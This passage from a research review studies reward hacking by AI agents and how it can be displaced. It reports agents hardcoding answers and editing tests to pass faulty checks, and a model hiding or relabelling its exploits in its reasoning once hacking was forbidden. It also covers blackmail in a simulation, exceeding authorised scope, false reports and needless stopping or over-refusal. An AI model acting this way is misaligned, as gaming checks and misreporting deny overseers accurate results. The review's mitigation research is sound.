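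Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows every answer's true quality. The displacement formula suggests that this is because the outcome depends on how features correlate in the policy's own answers, which a test set from another source may not show. A developer can distinguish the outcomes, for the biases it measures, by training the policy with and without the correction and comparing the quality and other biases of the answers. Lamparth and colleagues define redirection as any change in an untargeted bias, so even a welcome fall in flattery would count.

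Formatting has received less attention. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2026 paper, adjusts individual neurons in a reward model to counter biases related to several surface features. The method improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter, had fewer exclamation marks or overlapped less with other text. Accuracy fell on the corresponding pairs for paragraph breaks, although the paragraph adjustment helped in later tests of the answers the reward model selected. These results cover features the method targeted.

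### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, usually by averaging. If one model scores an off-topic answer too high, lower scores from the others can offset the error. Developers don't have to identify the biases in advance, but an ensemble only helps with errors that the models don't share. For example, if all five models in an ensemble give lists an extra half point, the average score for lists will also be half a point too high.

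*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of ensemble, each made up of five reward models. In one, the models were pretrained separately, pretraining being the first stage, in which a language model learns from general text. In the other, the models shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for the later training on human preferences. On a summarisation task, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3 percent with the ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90 percent with the separately pretrained one.

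The researchers then looked for specific exploits in policies trained with the more varied ensemble and found five. The share of a chatbot's answers in list format rose to about 50 percent, from roughly 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. A length penalty would have further rewarded these shorter summaries.

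Unlike most work on length, Eisenstein and colleagues measured several biases. The ensemble's results were broadly similar to its members' results, so these exploits neither disappeared nor clearly replaced others. Later researchers reduced the computing resources ensembles need by sharing parts between models or merging them, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes, but merging cannot remove a preference that every model has.

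### Correcting many features at once

If a policy can move from one bias to another, a developer could try to correct several at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained reward models on a mix of answer pairs that differed in length, jargon or vagueness. It measured how strongly each model favoured answers that were longer, vaguer or had more jargon.

| Feature | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
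| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | About 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | 38.5% | Not given |

Both features that had a human figure for comparison moved closer to it, and scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9 percent. No targeted bias grew as another shrank, which resembles the result in UrbanCars, where labels for both cues had helped. The figures do not cover biases other than the three targeted.

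Causal reward models are designed to separate the qualities that make an answer better from features that merely accompany them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested one on length and sycophancy and found that its scores depended less on both. When the training data contained a misleading sycophantic phrase, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on familiar kinds of data, and the causal model lost much less. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports better resistance to flattering but wrong answers. Both results concern how a reward model scores existing answers, so they cannot show how a policy trained on those scores would behave.

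The adversarially retrained reward model in the auditing experiments also reduced flattery, padding and gaming of code tests. But the model that attacked it had trained on those three exploits, so the experiment could not reveal a shift to a different one.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the trained policy instead. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, works out what a policy has learned to pursue by comparing its answers with those of the model it started from. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

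$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

so an answer that training made much more likely must have had a high reward. The researchers train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a group in which all the others come from the starting model, and the network's scores serve as the reconstructed reward. A second network breaks each score into contributions from many small features. The researchers flag the features that contribute unusually many points in a set of known hacks, then retrain the policy with those features ignored or penalised.

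In a policy with a length bias, the method flagged 22 features, including needless caveats, repetition and padding with lists. Correcting them together blocks some close substitutes for plain wordiness. Penalising these features cut the share of answers that were both longer and worse than an alternative from 42 to 16 percent. In a separate policy that refused too many harmless requests, such refusals fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, and the policy still refused harmful requests about as often as before. The main results do not show whether correcting length changed refusals, or whether correcting refusals changed length. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so it may miss a substitute that nobody has recognised.

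The results for the comparison methods include one measurement of an untargeted bias, the refusal of harmless requests. An ordinary length penalty reduced these refusals from 23.4 to 16.8 percent. A stronger KL penalty, which limits every kind of change, also reduced them, to 18.2 percent. Much of the improvement under the length penalty may therefore have come from weaker optimisation overall rather than from a diffusion of benefits.

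## Written rules and a legitimate way out

The measures discussed so far change the environment or the reward. A developer can also leave an exploit open and either forbid it in writing or give the agent an approved way to report that a task is broken.

Written rules and a legitimate way out both have counterparts in situational crime prevention. A sign that states the parking rules removes an excuse for parking illegally, and a free car park nearby makes it less tempting. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend similar measures for AI agents, including clear statements of what an agent may do and approved ways to give up on a task.

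In 2025, Francesca Gomez tested a reporting channel on ten AI models in a simulation where they could resort to blackmail. The channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73 to 1.21 percent. Blackmail does not exploit a proxy reward, so Gomez tried the same approach on coding agents in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026).

### Nine problems with faulty tests

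Gomez chose nine competition programming problems whose automatic checks were faulty. Most of the checks accepted only one answer where the problem allowed several, and some compared answers with incorrect reference data. The problems were solvable, but a correct solution could fail the checks. The agent could pass by hardcoding the expected answers, and it could also edit the visible tests.

Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times in each condition, for 360 rollouts per condition. The reporting channel was a tool for telling a human reviewer what was wrong, what the agent had tried and what the reviewer should do. The policy was a file in the agent's workspace that defined reward hacking and prohibited a list of exploits, including test editing and hardcoding. In another condition, the agent had only a short instruction against reward hacking in its prompt.

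| | Neither | Channel | Policy | Both | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers | 50 | 32 | 12 | 4 | 17 |
| Edited tests | 35 | 22 | 23 | 15 | 44 |
| All hacks | 85 | 54 | 35 | 19 | 61 |
| Share of rollouts | 23.6% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Edited tests with a correct solution | 30 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 33 |

With both the policy and the channel, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. The two that still hacked were Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 11 of its 45 rollouts with neither measure, 13 with the channel alone, 14 with the policy alone and 8 with both. The two increases are small enough to be due to chance.

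The models solved between 50 and 54 percent of the problems in every condition, so the measures did not noticeably interfere with honest work. The study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points.

### Whether test editing replaced hardcoding

With both measures, hardcoding fell by 46 and test editing by 20, so test editing became a larger share of a much smaller total. It made up 41 percent of hacks with neither measure, 66 percent under the policy and 79 percent with both. A developer who saw only these percentages might conclude that agents had switched from hardcoding to test editing.

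If hardcoding is treated as the targeted exploit, the displacement ratios are −0.72 for the channel, −0.32 for the policy and −0.43 for the two combined. But the policy also prohibited test editing, so the decline in test editing under the policy isn't evidence of a diffusion of benefits.

Gomez counted every test edit as a hack, even if the agent's solution was correct. An agent that solves the problem and corrects a faulty test has done the task, so many people would not call this reward hacking. Excluding those cases, the two measures together reduce the total from 55 hacks to 13. Hardcoding falls from 50 to 4, but the remaining test edits rise from 5 to 9. If all four additional edits replaced hardcoding, the displacement ratio would be 4/46, or about 0.09. That may be too high, because in six of the nine cases the wrong solution did not pass or Gomez could not establish what had happened.

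The results for the short instruction look more like displacement. Hardcoding fell by 33 and test editing rose by 9, a ratio of 0.27. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for the entire rise. Its test edits increased from 5 to 16 while its hardcoding stayed at 6, so it did not replace hardcoding with test editing. The instruction defined reward hacking as passing without a correct, general solution, and all 16 edits accompanied correct solutions, so the model may not have been breaking the instruction.

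The agents could have switched to another kind of hack that escaped notice. The language model that judged their final code labelled solutions "heuristic" when it found no sign of cheating but could not confirm that they were correct or general. The number of these solutions rose from 25 with neither measure to 34 with both. If all nine extra solutions were disguised hacks, they would offset 9 of the 66 hacks prevented.

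### How much the channel contributes

Agents filed 59 reports when they had only the reporting channel and 95 when they also had the policy. Only 2 of these 154 reports came from rollouts that contained a hack, and 153 identified the actual fault. Agents did not always give up on the task when they filed a report. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed 24 reports and submitted a correct solution in 10 of those rollouts.

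Most reports probably did not replace a hack, though. The channel alone produced 59 reports but only 31 fewer hacks, which suggests that at least 28 reports came from rollouts that would have been honest anyway. The prompt's statement that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests" may also have had an effect. With both the channel and the policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked less than under the policy alone, even though it filed no reports.

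The policy-only prompt also told an agent not to complete a task that conflicted with the policy, while the prompt for both measures told it to report the conflict. Some of the benefit of combining the measures may come from this change.

Nine problems from one benchmark are also a narrow basis for general conclusions, especially since hacking rates with neither measure in place ranged from 2.5 to 77.5 percent across them. Gomez excluded six of the 14 candidate models because they hacked in fewer than 8 percent of rollouts, so the 23.6 percent rate describes models already prone to hacking on these problems. The three OpenAI models lacked the text-editing tool that the others had, which made editing tests a less convenient substitute for hardcoding. That may be why they account for only one of the 95 test edits in the four main conditions.

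### Forbidding one exploit by name

A clearer test of displacement would forbid one exploit and count every form of cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 impossible coding tasks. The model passed 22 of them by special-casing, or writing code to fit a particular test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the prompt: "Do not special-case tests to make them pass."

With that sentence, the model cheated on one task, again by special-casing, and did not start cheating on any task it had previously handled honestly. It could have edited the tests instead, and in one run it did so briefly before restoring them. It passed 28 of 30 ordinary tasks with the rule and 29 without it.

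The measured displacement ratio is therefore zero, but this result comes from one model on small tasks. Without the rule, the model cheated only by special-casing, so it may have had little tendency to cheat in other ways.

Rules have been less effective on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on programming puzzles with contradictory tests. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time. Under the strictest, which told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong and not to fit their code to it, cheating fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. All four prompts also prohibited editing the tests, but the models could not edit them in this setting, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have switched to editing tests.

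On real software repairs, stricter prompt wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. Opus 4.1 cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the prompt explicitly prohibited.

A legitimate way out helped some models much more. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a repair task by flagging it for a human, cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but it fell much less for Opus 4.1. These totals include every successful exploit, so any shift to other exploits in GPT-5 and o3 was much smaller than the reduction. Flagging also ended the run, so the agent couldn't try something else afterward.

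*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models in games, reports that every model hacked less when the prompt told it to follow the rules. Hacking fell further when the prompt forbade it, but some remained.

A rule can also cover exploits its author has not thought of. The principles in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) require an agent to report contradictory tests and still implement the task as written. An agent that is unsure whether an approach is legitimate must assume it is not. Such a rule leaves fewer gaps than a list of banned exploits, provided the model follows it.

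### Rules during and after training

Gomez and Ghosh tested models that had finished training. During training, a written rule does not change the reward, so the algorithm still reinforces any violation that succeeds.

Suppose a rule makes both exploits in the earlier KL example 100 times rarer in the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy hacks in about 4 percent of rollouts instead of 82 percent, but at β = 0.05 it still hacks in 95 percent. A rule can also delay hacking without preventing it. If an exploit doubles in frequency every 20 training steps, making it 100 times rarer at the start delays it by about 130 steps.

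In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models for 500 steps on hard programming problems with tests that were easy to fool. Each version of the prompt described three exploits, then encouraged hacking, permitted it, prohibited it or took no position. Prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it, but almost all passing answers were hacks under every version.

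The models mostly used the same exploit under every prompt, so the rules did not lead them to a different one. This was a severe test, because the models could rarely solve the problems honestly and the prompt described the exploits.

The prohibition also changed what some models wrote in their reasoning. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged the exploit in about 98 percent of its hacks. When told not to hack, it never acknowledged the exploit. It usually left the exploit out of its reasoning, and in about a fifth of cases it presented the exploit as legitimate or even as a safeguard against reward hacking.

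Adding a rule after training may not undo what a model has learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking raised gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate on impossible tasks from 3 to 38 percent, even though the evaluation prompt told the model to flag contradictory tests and leave them unchanged. Mixing in training on a written constitution did not lower the rate. The models that Redwood Research trained to hack also came to ignore a prompt against hacking.

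### Rewarding a model for stopping

Developers can train a model to take a legitimate way out by rewarding it when it correctly reports a broken task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit as one cause of the July 2026 break-in. The company says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it gives no results for these graders.

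OpenAI later tested whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Rewards for stopping may partly explain this result, but the two models differ in many other ways.

The size of the reward determines when stopping is worthwhile. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a question-answering scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, so declining is better when $p$ is below 50 percent.

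This calculation changes if a coding agent has an exploit that always passes the tests. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1, a detected hack earns −1, and stopping earns 0. If the developer detects a share $d$ of hacks, hacking earns $1-2d$ on average, so stopping is better only if more than half of hacks are detected. A reward for stopping therefore cannot replace detection unless it is at least as large as the reward for a successful hack.

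*TIAR* proposes adjusting the reward for stopping based on how often other attempts at the same question succeed, from 1 when they all fail to −1 when they all succeed. This would work badly for coding agents if hacks went undetected. If every other attempt passed by altering the tests, the task would appear easy, and an agent that honestly stopped would receive −1.

If the reward is too large, a model may instead stop on tasks it could have solved. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the size of a fixed reward to control how often a model stops. But if the model stops in every rollout of a task, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the model may never start trying again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and links them to problems other researchers encountered in training, including an "abstention trap".

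Stopping and reporting can therefore become exploits themselves. Cursor's coding model learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Gomez's agents earned nothing for their reports, which may be one reason the reports were so accurate. Gomez also cites an experiment by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

As one safeguard, a developer could mix sound tasks with tasks it has deliberately broken, and reward a report only when the task is broken. A developer measuring displacement after such training should count false reports and unnecessary stops as well as hacks.
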